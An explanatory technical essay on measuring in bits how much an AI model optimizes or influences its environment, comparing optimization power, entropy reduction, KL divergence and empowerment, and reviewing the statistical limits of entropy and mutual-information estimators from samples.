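# Can we estimate from data how much optimization a large AI model exerts on its environment?

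## What would count as a measure of optimization

Researchers on AI risk use "optimization" to mean steering the world toward some outcomes and away from others. A chess engine steers a game toward checkmate. A language model with a web browser and an email account may steer the outcome of a customer's refund request, a company's schedule or the contents of a code repository. Since about 2000, researchers in control theory, artificial life and AI safety have proposed several ways to measure such steering in bits, the unit engineers use for information.

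With a numerical measure of optimization, an evaluator could compare systems that do quite different things, or notice that a new model changes its surroundings much more than the old one did, without first listing every kind of effect worth worrying about. But researchers haven't agreed on one. The proposed measures count different things, so the same very simple policy can score 10 bits, 1 bit or 0 bits depending on the measure.

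### Outcomes with and without the model

In these proposals, a model takes an action and the environment then ends in one of a list of possible outcomes. The action may be one command or a whole day's sequence of messages and tool calls. The model may act differently on two runs from the same starting point, and the environment may respond differently to the same action, so the outcomes have to be described with probabilities. The *outcome distribution*, P, gives the probability of each outcome when the model acts. The *default distribution*, Q, gives the probabilities of the same outcomes without the model, or with a stated reference policy in its place. A policy here is any rule for choosing actions, including a random one.

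For an agent that sorts a company's support tickets, the default could be the queue as it would stand if nobody touched it, or as last year's software would have left it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 LessWrong post that compares several proposals, allows Q to represent beliefs about what happens if one does not act or if one takes some default action. Any figure in bits depends on that choice and on how finely the outcomes are divided.

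One toy example, a panel of ten switches, can illustrate all the measures. Left alone, each switch is on or off with equal probability, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely settings. Someone has ranked the settings from best to worst. A very simple model's policy is to take one fixed action, which always leaves the panel in the setting ranked 512th.

### Entropy, divergence, mutual information and capacity

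Information theory starts from surprise. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of it, so an event with probability one half carries 1 bit and an event with probability 1/1,024 carries 10. *Entropy* is the average surprise of a random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. John Wentworth explains entropy in terms of code lengths in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). Morse code shortens messages by giving the common letter "e" one symbol and the rare "q" four. Entropy is the smallest average number of bits per outcome that any such code can achieve. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

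The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average log-ratio by which P departs from Q, with the average taken over P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed per outcome when outcomes come from P but the code was built for Q. If Q is a fair coin and P is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters. A die that always lands on six diverges from a fair die by 2.58 bits. If P gives any probability to an outcome that Q rules out, the divergence is infinite, which is a practical problem when Q has to be estimated from data.

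*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(A;X) = H(X) − H(X|A)

Here H(X|A) is the average entropy that remains in X for someone who knows A. Learning that a fair die landed on an even number leaves three possibilities instead of six. The entropy drops from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the parity of the roll and the number rolled have 1 bit of mutual information. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

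Suppose now that a person places a coin heads up or tails up as they choose, but their hand slips one time in ten and the coin ends the other way. If they choose each side equally often, the choice and the result share 0.53 bits. If they choose heads nine times in ten, the figure falls to 0.21, and if they always choose heads it is zero. The hand and the coin are the same in all three cases. *Channel capacity* removes the dependence on habit by taking the best case over all ways of choosing:

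C = max over p(a) of I(A;X)

For the slipping hand the maximum is at equal use, so the capacity is 0.53 bits whatever the person actually does.

### Yudkowsky's optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that starts from preferences. Rank all outcomes from best to worst by the lights of the supposed optimizer. Find the outcome that actually came about, and work out what share of the space is at least that good. The smaller the share, the smaller the target that the optimizer hit. With the default distribution as the yardstick for size, optimization power is

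OP(x) = −log₂ Q(outcomes at least as good as x)

The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, since a quarter of the default probability lies on outcomes at least that good. A policy's score is the average OP over its outcome distribution. On the switch panel, the setting ranked 512th out of 1,024 scores 1 bit, because half of the settings are at least as good and −log₂(1/2) = 1.

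Alex Altair works out small cases of the same quantity in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). With three coin flips and a preference for heads, three heads score 3 bits, two heads score 1 bit, and one head scores about 0.19 bits, because seven of the eight sequences have at least one head. Altair also notes that the median state already has 1 bit, so a system that nobody is steering does not score zero, and therefore prefers to work with differences between two states. The baseline is also above zero on the switch panel, where a setting drawn at random from the default has an average optimization power of 1.44 bits, more than the fixed policy achieves.

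Yudkowsky motivates the measure in Bayesian terms, as the surprise of an observer who assumes that no optimizer is present, so that a high score is strong evidence for one. A commenter on the post objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values, because evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is under each hypothesis, not on the probability of doing at least that well by chance. If any real optimizer would reach 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right to me about inference, but the measure still describes how small a target somebody hit.

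A harder problem for AI evaluation is where the ranking of outcomes comes from, because a ranking chosen after the fact can make any result look optimized. Thirty coin flips always produce some string, and a mind said to have wanted exactly that string would be credited with 30 bits of optimization power. Likewise, deciding afterwards that the 512th setting was the model's favorite raises the model's score from 1 bit to 10. Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to describe the goal, and to accept a claim about what a mind wants only if it shortens the description of later observations by more than that. This rule is sensible but hard to satisfy for a model whose goals nobody knows.

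Yudkowsky did not expect people to calculate the measure exactly for most real problems. He presented it as a gold standard, like full Bayesian updating, a standard for reasoning that no one fully meets.

### Variants that use utilities

A ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best and far better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explores ways to account for these differences using a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant to them all leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so a measure that changes under those operations is suspect.

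One variant measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. It takes the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and the score is minus the log of that share. If utility on the switch panel falls by one unit per rank, the setting ranked 512th scores 0.41 bits. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, but changing the worst outcome does. Adding a disaster with enormous negative utility and zero probability therefore changes the score, even though nothing that can happen has changed. The post is right about this defect, but it says that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. Under the definition above, the addition raises the score toward Yudkowsky's 1 bit, because all the real outcomes now have nearly the same utility relative to the worst one.

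Wentworth's proposal links utility to description length. For any utility function u over a finite list of outcomes, one can construct a probability distribution M in which M(x) is proportional to 2 to the power u(x), so that better outcomes are more probable and have shorter codes. The average number of bits needed to record the outcomes with a code built for M is then a constant minus the expected utility. Raising expected utility and shortening the description are the same task. The description length also splits in two:

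average code length = H(P) + D(P‖M)

To optimize, on this account, is to make the world more predictable and to make its distribution resemble M.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why this quantity cannot serve as a count of optimization in bits. The number of bits that one action gains over another is just the difference in expected utility, so it depends on the arbitrary unit chosen for utility. If each setting in the top half of the panel's ranking has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, the fixed policy gains half a bit over the default. With 100 in place of 1, the preferences are the same but the gain is 50 bits.

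Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the theory of agents, has suggested a different fix, which counts only the smallest departure from the default, measured in KL divergence, that would achieve at least the same expected utility. If each rank is worth one unit of utility, the setting ranked 512th is only slightly better than the default average, and a very small change to the default probabilities would do as well. The score is therefore about two millionths of a bit, so this measure counts almost none of what the model did to the panel as optimization.

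### Entropy reduction and distance from the default

Other measures leave out preferences. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd treat a controller as something that removes uncertainty from a system, and define its effect as the system's entropy before control minus its entropy after. If we use the default distribution as the "before", the switch panel's entropy goes from 10 bits to zero, a reduction of 10 bits.

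Touchette and Lloyd separate open-loop control, which ignores the state of the system in the way a hand brake does, from closed-loop control, which uses a sensor. Their main theorem, which they first published in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ties the two together:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, maximum) + I(X;C)

X is the initial state of the system and C is the state of the controller. A controller that senses the system can remove more entropy than the best blind controller, but the extra is at most the number of bits it gathers about the system. The panel's fixed action is blind but removes all 10 bits, because it sends all 1,024 settings to the same one. A large fall in entropy therefore need not mean that the model had any information about its surroundings. A controller that could only flip switches or leave them alone would have to read all ten before it could force them into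 a chosen setting, because flipping maps distinct settings to distinct settings and so preserves entropy.

An evaluator who measures entropy reduction has to specify which variables to include, because the laws of physics forbid a fall in total entropy. Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that an agent can reduce the entropy of only part of the world. It can release the difference as waste heat, absorb it into its own memory, or use information it already shares with that part.

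The KL divergence of P from Q is the other preference-free candidate. For the panel it is log₂(1 / (1/1,024)), again 10 bits, because the divergence equals the fall in entropy when all default outcomes are equally likely. *Do-Divergence*, a post about Maxwell's demon (the imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules through a small door), gives a physical example. A demon that gathers n molecules into one half of a container produces a divergence of about n bits, and the entropy changes by the same amount.

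Entropy reduction and divergence can differ when the default distribution is uneven. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten by default, and a model makes it land tails nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits before and after. Entropy reduction is therefore zero, while the divergence is 2.5 bits. A model can also raise entropy, for example by scrambling a tidy database. An evaluator who measured only entropy reduction would then record negative optimization, even though the divergence is large. Divergence is therefore better for detecting that a model has changed its environment.

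### Empowerment, and influence an agent does not use

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), were after something else: a general-purpose motive for animals and robots, to replace utility functions that designers have to craft for each task. They observed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. In the board game Othello, the number of available moves is a fair guide to how well a player stands. Counting actions is too crude, since different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. So they treated the path from actions to later sensor readings as a communication channel and took its capacity:

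E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's sensor reading after them. Later work often replaces the sensor reading with the state of the environment. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states.

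Empowerment is a maximum, so it describes what an agent could do. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with a full tank, which has more empowerment than a car with an empty one. This is true even if neither car leaves the garage. *Effective empowerment* measures the influence an agent exercises. It is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the agent follows, and it can never exceed empowerment. The person with the slipping hand always has an empowerment of 0.53 bits, but their effective empowerment is 0.53, 0.21 or zero bits, depending on their habit.

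Abel and colleagues make the same distinction between potential and actual influence. They build on an earlier definition by Philippe Capdepuy, which allows the agent to react to what it observes along the way and counts only information that flows from actions to observations. Their definition takes the maximum over a set of permitted agents, so if the set contains only one, the result is that agent's actual influence. They prove that an environment with no randomness cannot influence an agent in their sense, because it could not have behaved differently, and their formalism treats agents and environments symmetrically. An agent with no randomness, such as a language model that always emits its most probable token, therefore has zero actual influence, however skilled it is.

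Critics also object that empowerment has no connection to what anybody wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies how an AI adviser can erode a person's control, uses empowerment only as a sanity check, because one cannot tell from the number of bits lost what the person can still achieve by their own standards. The objection is weaker when the aim is to measure an AI model's reach rather than a person's welfare, since an evaluator may well want to know how many distinct states a model could bring about before knowing which of them it would prefer.

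### One panel, several policies

The fixed policy on the switch panel has zero mutual information between action and outcome because its action never varies. Its empowerment is also zero if that action is the only one available. If the model has 1,024 available actions, each forcing a different setting, empowerment is 10 bits, whichever action the model uses. The table compares the fixed policy with two others in this second case, with all values in bits.

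| Policy | Entropy reduction | KL divergence from default | Optimization power | Mutual information of action and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the setting ranked 512th | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the best setting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One of the 1,024 actions at random | 0 | 0 | 1.44 on average | 10 |

All the numbers in the top row are correct. Entropy falls by 10 bits because an observer would need the answers to ten yes-or-no questions to know how the switches are set before the model acts, and none afterwards. The 10 bits of divergence mean that a single look at the panel gives evidence of 1,024 to 1 for "the model acted" over "nobody did". Optimization power is only 1 bit because half of all default settings are at least as good as the model's, so the model achieved little by that ranking. Recording the model's actions doesn't help predict differences between runs, because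 there are none.

The bottom row shows the reverse case. The model completely controls the panel on every run, but the panel's statistics are exactly what they would have been without the model, so only the mutual information detects its effect.

The choice of measure depends on what an evaluator is worried about. Entropy or divergence suits the worry that a model will lock its environment into a single state. Optimization power is the natural choice if the worry is skilled pursuit of a known goal, and mutual information is if the worry is that the environment depends on whatever the model happens to choose. Zero mutual information doesn't show that a model is harmless, since the model that always picks the same setting scores zero even though it has taken over the panel completely.

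### What has to be estimated

On the panel, every probability is known. For a real model, the probabilities have to be estimated from observations, and each measure requires a different quantity. Optimization power requires a ranking of outcomes and a *tail probability*, the default chance of doing at least as well. An outcome worth 10 bits occurs about once in 1,024 default runs, and one worth 40 bits about once in a trillion. Entropy reduction requires the *entropies* of both distributions over all outcomes. The KL divergence requires the *ratio* of P to Q at the outcomes the model reaches, which may be the ones that almost never occur in default runs. Effective empowerment requires the *mutual information* between actions and outcomes, which depends on their joint distribution. Empowerment also requires a search over all the policies the model might have followed. Klyubin and colleagues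 note that efficient algorithms for this search exist, but these algorithms start from a known channel.

There are also many more than 1,024 possible outcomes. If the outcome is a document of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible documents, and evaluators will see only a tiny fraction of them.

Researchers disagree about what to do about this. Some theorists hold that no method can certify a large value from a feasible number of samples unless it assumes something about the form of the distributions. Developers of learned estimators reply that real data are highly structured, and that neural networks can exploit this structure well enough to give useful estimates. Others propose using the probability a language model supplies for every token it emits to compute bounds on its influence. Still others would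 give up on measuring total influence and instead measure, by experiment, how much a model changes a few outcomes chosen in advance for their importance.

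## Estimating entropy by counting and by nearest neighbours

The most direct way to estimate any of these quantities is to run the model many times and count how often each outcome occurs. This gives the *plug-in estimate*, which uses the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. It works well when each outcome occurs many times but fails when most occur only once, as is usual for a system that writes text.

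### Counting outcomes

Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, describe the method as dividing each outcome's count by the number of samples, N, then putting these fractions into the entropy formula in place of the probabilities. If one outcome occurs on five runs out of ten, a second on three and a third on two, the fractions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimate is 1.49 bits.

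On average this estimate is too low. If someone flips a fair coin twice, half the time the flips agree and the estimated entropy is zero, and half the time they differ and it is 1 bit. The average estimate is half a bit, although the true entropy is 1 bit. The observed frequency of heads is right on average, but entropy is a concave function of the probabilities (its graph bends downward), so errors in the frequencies lower the estimate more than they raise it. Arora and colleagues prove the general case with Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average input.

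The plug-in estimate also cannot exceed log₂ N bits, the value it takes when all N samples are different and each outcome has a frequency of 1/N. The limit is about 9.97 bits for a thousand samples and 19.9 for a million. A document of 1,000 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has an entropy of about 16,600 bits. Real documents are much more predictable, but even at one bit per token their entropy would be 1,000 bits, and the plug-in estimate would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ documents to reach it.

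### Correcting the bias

The oldest correction, due to Miller and Madow, adds a fixed amount to the plug-in estimate:

H(corrected) = H(plug-in) + (K − 1) / 2N   (in nats)

In N samples, the observed frequency of an outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p)/N, and the function −p ln p has second derivative −1/p. The expected error in that outcome's term is about half the product of the two, or −(1 − p)/2N. Adding this up over the K outcomes that can occur gives −(K − 1)/2N, which determines the size of the correction.

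The panel of ten switches has 1,024 equally likely settings and an entropy of 10 bits. With 10,000 observations, the plug-in estimate is about 9.93 bits, and the correction brings it to 10.00. With 100 observations, the plug-in estimate is about 6.5 bits and the correction adds 7.4, for a total of 13.9 bits, which is impossible with 1,024 settings. Some versions of the correction, such as the one that *Neural Joint Entropy Estimation* (2020) describes, set K to the number of outcomes seen at least once. With the same 100 observations, that gives about 7.2 bits, which is far too low. The correction is only the first term of a series, and it helps only when there are many more samples than outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) recounts Liam Paninski's result that if the numbers of samples and outcomes grow in proportion, the worst-case error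 of both the plain and the corrected estimate never goes to zero.

Later estimators try to account for unseen outcomes. Chao and Shen's estimator counts *singletons*, outcomes that occurred exactly once. If 30 of 100 samples are singletons, it estimates that unseen outcomes have 30% of the total probability and multiplies all observed frequencies by 0.7. It then divides each observed outcome's contribution to the entropy by the probability that the outcome would appear in the sample, so that the rare outcomes in the sample also represent the rare ones that are missing. The NSB estimator, by Nemenman and colleagues, is Bayesian. With very many possible outcomes, an ordinary prior over distributions almost fixes the entropy before any data arrive, so NSB uses a mixture of priors that makes all entropy values about equally plausible at the start.

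A third idea uses polynomials. Entropy is hard to estimate mostly because of rare outcomes, since −p log p is very steep near zero and an outcome with a tiny probability shows up once or not at all. Powers of p are easier to estimate. If an outcome occurs n times in N samples, then n(n − 1)/(N(N − 1)) equals p² on average, and similar expressions exist for higher powers. So one can replace the steep part of the curve with a close polynomial approximation, estimate the polynomial without bias, and keep a corrected plug-in estimate for the common outcomes. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) shows that this construction is essentially the best possible in the worst case, though it reduces the number of samples needed only from somewhat more than K to about K/log K.

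These corrections help on moderately large problems. Arora and colleagues drew between 100 and 100,000 words from the word frequencies of five languages and compared six estimators. All but one of the alternatives to the plug-in estimate were more accurate than it at every sample size. The exception, a simpler relative of Chao and Shen's method, was the most accurate of the six below about 2,000 words but began to overestimate the entropy in larger samples.

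### Why mutual information can come out too high

Mutual information combines three entropies:

I(A;X) = H(A) + H(X) − H(A,X)

The plug-in method underestimates all three entropies, but it usually underestimates the joint entropy H(A,X) the most, because A and X together have many more possible combinations of values than either has values alone. The joint entropy is subtracted in the formula for mutual information, so the mutual information estimate comes out too high. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains the same effect in recordings of nerve cells, where each stimulus has only a few trials.

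The Miller–Madow calculation gives the approximate size of the error. For variables with r and s possible values, the plug-in joint entropy is too low by (rs − 1)/2N nats, according to *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026). The two single entropies are also too low, which offsets part of this error and leaves the mutual information too high by (r − 1)(s − 1)/2N nats. For two fair dice rolled together 100 times, the estimated mutual information will average about 0.18 bits, although the dice are independent.

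This kind of error can appear in published work. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the association between gendered nouns for inanimate things and the adjectives that modify them. For Spanish, the plug-in estimate of the association was 20.5% of the largest possible value, and the NSB estimate was 10.5%. For Arabic, the estimates were 45.3% and 34.8%. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages they tested, so it is probably real in those, but the plug-in estimate had exaggerated it.

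Much worse errors are possible when the variables have more values. Suppose A and X are independent and each is uniform over 2²⁰ values, or about a million. An evaluator collects 1,000 pairs. In each column of the data there will be about half a repeated value on average, so nearly all the values are unique, and so are all the pairs. The three plug-in entropies are each about log₂ 1,000, and the estimate is

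9.96 + 9.96 − 9.97 ≈ 9.96 bits

The true value is zero. If X were an exact copy of A, the true value would be 20 bits and the estimate would still be 9.96, so the evaluator cannot tell from the estimate whether the variables are unrelated or identical.

This is the normal case for an agent that writes text. If a model sends 1,000 different emails and receives 1,000 different replies, the plug-in estimate of its effective empowerment is 9.97 bits, even if the recipients wrote their replies without reading the emails. *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations* (Mölter and Goodhill, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about brains, using a model of sensory processing. When the population of neurons is large, any fixed number of recorded responses will almost certainly all be different, so the estimated information between stimulus and response equals the entropy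 of the stimulus, whatever the real relation between them.

The standard corrections can't fix this. In the million-value example, adding the Miller–Madow term to each of the three entropies, with K as the number of values seen, raises the estimate from 9.96 to about 10.7 bits. Using the product formula (r − 1)(s − 1)/2N with the same counts instead lowers it to about −700 bits.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) documents the same failure on real networks. These networks divide their inputs into regions and act as a linear function within each one, and the paper estimates how much information an input's region gives about its class. Its measure of sampling is the *occupancy*, the number of distinct regions seen divided by the number of samples. Below an occupancy of 0.05, the corrections were smaller than the differences between training runs, and the plug-in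 estimate was reliable. Above 0.9, Miller–Madow gave an average of −2.5 bits, which is visibly wrong because this information can't be negative. Three more sophisticated corrections stayed within 0.07 bits of the maximum possible value, as the uncorrected estimate did, and this failure is more dangerous because the result looks plausible.

Agreement between training runs does not show that the plug-in estimate is accurate either. Its spread across runs was 0.148 bits at low occupancy and 0.025 bits at occupancies above 0.3, so the estimate was most consistent where it was most biased. In a control experiment from the same paper, on a dataset with 114 test points, one set of wide networks trained on the correct labels reached 97% accuracy, with an estimate of 0.949 bits. Another set trained on randomly scrambled labels did little better than always guessing the more common class, but the estimate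 was still 0.946 bits.

### Nearest neighbors

When the data are numbers rather than symbols, one can use the distances between them. The crude way is to sort the numbers into bins and count, which brings back all the problems above and adds a choice of bin width. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid bins. Their method, usually abbreviated KSG, works on one data point at a time:

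1. Plot all N pairs (a, x) in a plane and pick one of them.
2. Find its k-th nearest neighbor, where k is a small number such as 3, and draw a square centered on the point that just reaches this neighbor.
3. Extend the square into a vertical strip and count the other points in it, n_A. These are the points with a similar value of a, whatever their x. Do the same with a horizontal strip to get n_X.
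4. Repeat for every point and average.

The estimate, in nats, is

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_X + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm except for small numbers. If we replace ψ with the logarithm, each point contributes roughly log[kN / (n_A n_X)]. If the variables are independent, the share of points in the square should be the product of the shares in the two strips. With 1,000 points and k = 4, the square holds 0.4% of the data, so each strip should hold about 6.3%, or 63 points. The ratio is then 4,000/3,969, and its logarithm is about zero. If each strip holds only 8 points, the square holds far more points than independence would predict, and the contribution is log₂(4,000/64), or about 6 bits.

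Estimating the three entropies separately from neighbor distances would smooth the data at different scales, because the k-th neighbor is farther away in the plane than along either axis, and the errors would not cancel when the estimates were combined. KSG instead uses the same distance for all three. Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that the estimate averages zero for independent variables, for every distribution they tried, and conjectured without proof that this is exact. KSG would therefore handle the million-value example well if the values were ordinary numbers, giving an estimate near 0 instead of near 10. It can't do so if the values are customer names or database keys, which have no natural distance. For text, an evaluator would first have to turn each document into a list of numbers, and the estimate would depend on the method used.

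The derivation of KSG assumes that the probability density is constant inside each small square, which is reasonable for weakly related variables if there are enough data. When two variables are strongly dependent, the points lie along a thin line or curve, and the square around each point is empty except for a diagonal sliver. KSG spreads the sliver's probability over the whole square and so underestimates how concentrated the data are.

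Neither strip can hold fewer points than the square does, so n_A and n_X are never much below k and the estimate has a ceiling. In *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) proved that, for two variables and a version of KSG that uses rectangles instead of squares, this ceiling is at most ln(N − 1) + (k − 1)/k nats. With k = 1 this is about log N, the same limit as for counting. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the true mutual information. For example, if A is uniform between 0 and 1 and X is A plus a random error of at most one millionth, the mutual information is about 20 bits, and estimating it to within 0.1 nats requires at least 900,000 samples. The paper's simulations needed more samples than the theoretical minimum.

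With too few samples, counting can give a large estimate of mutual information for unrelated variables, where KSG gives about zero, but both methods underestimate a very strong dependence. KSG is therefore better for detecting whether a model has any influence than for measuring a strong influence.

Gao and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which fits a small tilted rectangle to the k neighbors around each point and uses its area instead of the upright rectangle's, unless the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In a test with a linear relationship among five variables, KSG had not converged after 100,000 samples, while the new method was accurate after 100. The new method needed many more samples for a curved relationship in five dimensions, because it assumes that the data look like a straight line or a flat surface up close. A follow-up, *Estimating Mutual Information by Local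 Gaussian Approximation* (2015), fits a small bell curve around each point instead. Both methods can produce estimates above log N because they assume more about the data, and those large estimates are only as reliable as the assumptions.

Repeated values are also a problem for KSG, which assumes that no two points coincide. They are likely when an agent often issues the same command. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports five networks in which between 23% and 78% of the test points had exactly the same internal representation. The distance from these points to their nearest neighbors was zero, and their neighborhoods included the whole group of identical points. For one of these networks, which classified 98% of its test points correctly, two counting methods estimated the information at 0.7 to 0.8 bits, but KSG returned −0.47.

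### A measure of agency estimated by counting

A recent proposal for measuring agency shows how hard these errors can be to rule out. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define *bi-predictability* as

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is what the agent observes, A is its action and S′ is what it observes next. The numerator is the information that S and A together give about S′, and the denominator is the sum of the entropies of all three. P can't exceed 1/2, because two variables never share more information than the smaller of their entropies. Hafez and colleagues argue that agents must fall below this limit because choosing actions uses up some of the total entropy, and that a system without actions can come close to it.

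They tested this on 21 trained controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 sensor readings and 6 motors. P was 0.33 ± 0.02 for these controllers and about 0.475 for a double pendulum, which has no action variable. A companion paper, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), treats the value near 1/3 as a structural property of agency.

The researchers standardized each of the runner's variables and sorted its values into three bins of equal width. They then grouped the variables by body part (front leg, back leg and torso) and joined the bin labels in each group into composite symbols. They estimated the entropies by counting how often each symbol occurred in sliding windows of 300 time steps. Even with only three bins per variable, six variables have 729 possible combinations, and all 17 sensors together have about 129 million.

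Suppose every symbol in a window were unique. (The arithmetic that follows is this reference's own, not Hafez and colleagues'.) Each of the three entropies would be log₂ 300, or 8.23 bits. The entropies of the pair (S,A) and of the full triple would also be 8.23, so the estimated mutual information would be 8.23 + 8.23 − 8.23 = 8.23 bits, and

P = 8.23 / (3 × 8.23) = 1/3

Without an action variable, the denominator has only two terms and P = 1/2. Any system would give these values, including one that produced random numbers.

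The runner's data were less saturated than that. The papers also report an asymmetry, ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′), which simplifies to H(S′) − H(S,A). It would be zero if every symbol were unique, but for the runner it was −0.56 ± 0.22 bits, so some observations must have repeated within the windows. But partial saturation can still produce the same P. If no observation–action pair occurs twice in a window, each pair has only one recorded next observation, so the next observation looks perfectly predictable whether or not it is. If S, A and S′ also have 7.67 bits of entropy each, the asymmetry is −0.56 bits and P is exactly 1/3.

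The reported value of 0.33 could also be correct. In a physics simulator, the current observation and action may almost determine the next observation. If the three entropies are also about equal, the true value of P is about 1/3. We can't tell from the reported value which explanation is right.

The companion paper calls the drop below 1/2 "genuine rather than a binning artifact", partly because 1/3 is well below the limit, but saturation also gives 1/3. The paper also argues that any bias from binning would affect systems with and without agency equally. Saturation affects them differently, pushing a system with an action variable toward 1/3 and one without toward 1/2. The researchers used three bins because four gave unreliable entropy estimates, which suggests that the windows were short for the number of symbols. They leave a systematic test of bin counts and window lengths to future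 work.

Saturation doesn't explain all their results. The pendulum's reported figures imply an entropy of about 2.5 to 3.6 bits per state, far below 8.23, so its states repeated often. Its P may instead be high because the researchers took 1,000 readings per second, and at that rate a swinging pendulum is usually still in the same bin at the next reading. In conversations between language models, the researchers computed P from token frequencies and got 0.275 ± 0.029, somewhat below the saturated value.

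P may also be useful as an alarm even if its value is wrong, because it only has to change when something breaks. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the runners with noise, pushes and stronger gravity. Monitoring P and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for monitoring the reward. They did not separately measure how often the alarm went off when nothing had happened.

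Two checks on the existing recordings would help decide between the explanations for the runner. One is to report how many distinct symbols and pairs each window contains. The other is to shuffle the next observations within each window, which destroys any real connection to the actions, and recompute P. If P is still about 0.33, the original figure is no evidence of a connection.

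## The case that large values cannot be certified from samples

The failures described so far belong to particular estimators, and a better one might avoid them. Several theorems, however, apply to every possible estimator. The most important shows that with N samples and no assumptions about the form of the distributions, nobody can guarantee that a mutual information is much larger than 2 log₂ N bits. With a thousand samples, we can certify at most about 27 bits, while an agent that writes text could share hundreds of bits with its environment.

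### Unbiased estimators and small samples

Since counting underestimates entropy on average, one might look for a correction that makes the average exactly right. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives a short proof that none exists. Take two flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p. An estimator is a rule that assigns a number to each result, say a to two heads, b to one of each and c to two tails. Its average value is

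a p² + 2b p(1 − p) + c(1 − p)²

This is a polynomial in p, and it remains a polynomial with more flips or more outcomes, though a longer one. Entropy is not a polynomial, because its graph rises infinitely steeply from p = 0, so no choice of numbers makes the two agree for every coin. The same proof works for mutual information.

This result alone is not a serious problem, because a bias of a hundredth of a bit would hardly matter. The large bias that remains when samples are scarce is more serious. Paninski showed that bias can persist when the numbers of samples and outcomes grow in proportion. His result covers the plug-in and Miller–Madow estimates and the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn. When there are far fewer samples than equally likely outcomes, Miller–Madow removes only half a nat of the bias and the jackknife only one nat.

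As with the ReLU networks, estimates that agree closely can still be badly wrong. With 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of the plug-in estimate is at most 0.13 bits for any distribution. Yet for long random texts, the estimate would be more than 1,000 bits too low. Paninski concludes that published error bars are often misleadingly small.

When samples are scarcer still, for example when their number grows only as the square root of the number of outcomes, no estimator converges to the true entropy. Hardly any outcome then occurs more than two or three times. The only information the sample gives about the entropy is its *pattern of repeats*, meaning how many outcomes occurred once, how many twice and so on. Distributions with very different entropies can produce the same pattern.

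### How many samples are enough

The limit turned out to lie slightly below one sample per outcome. Paninski (2004), in *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, proved that an accurate estimator exists in that range, without constructing a practical one. Valiant and Valiant (2015), in *Estimating the Unseen*, describe a method that needs on the order of k/log k samples for k outcomes, which is optimal up to a constant factor. Yihong Wu and Pengkun Yang, in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, worked out how the requirement depends on the permitted error ε. Up to a constant factor, the number of samples must be the larger of

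k / (ε log k)  and  (log k)² / ε²

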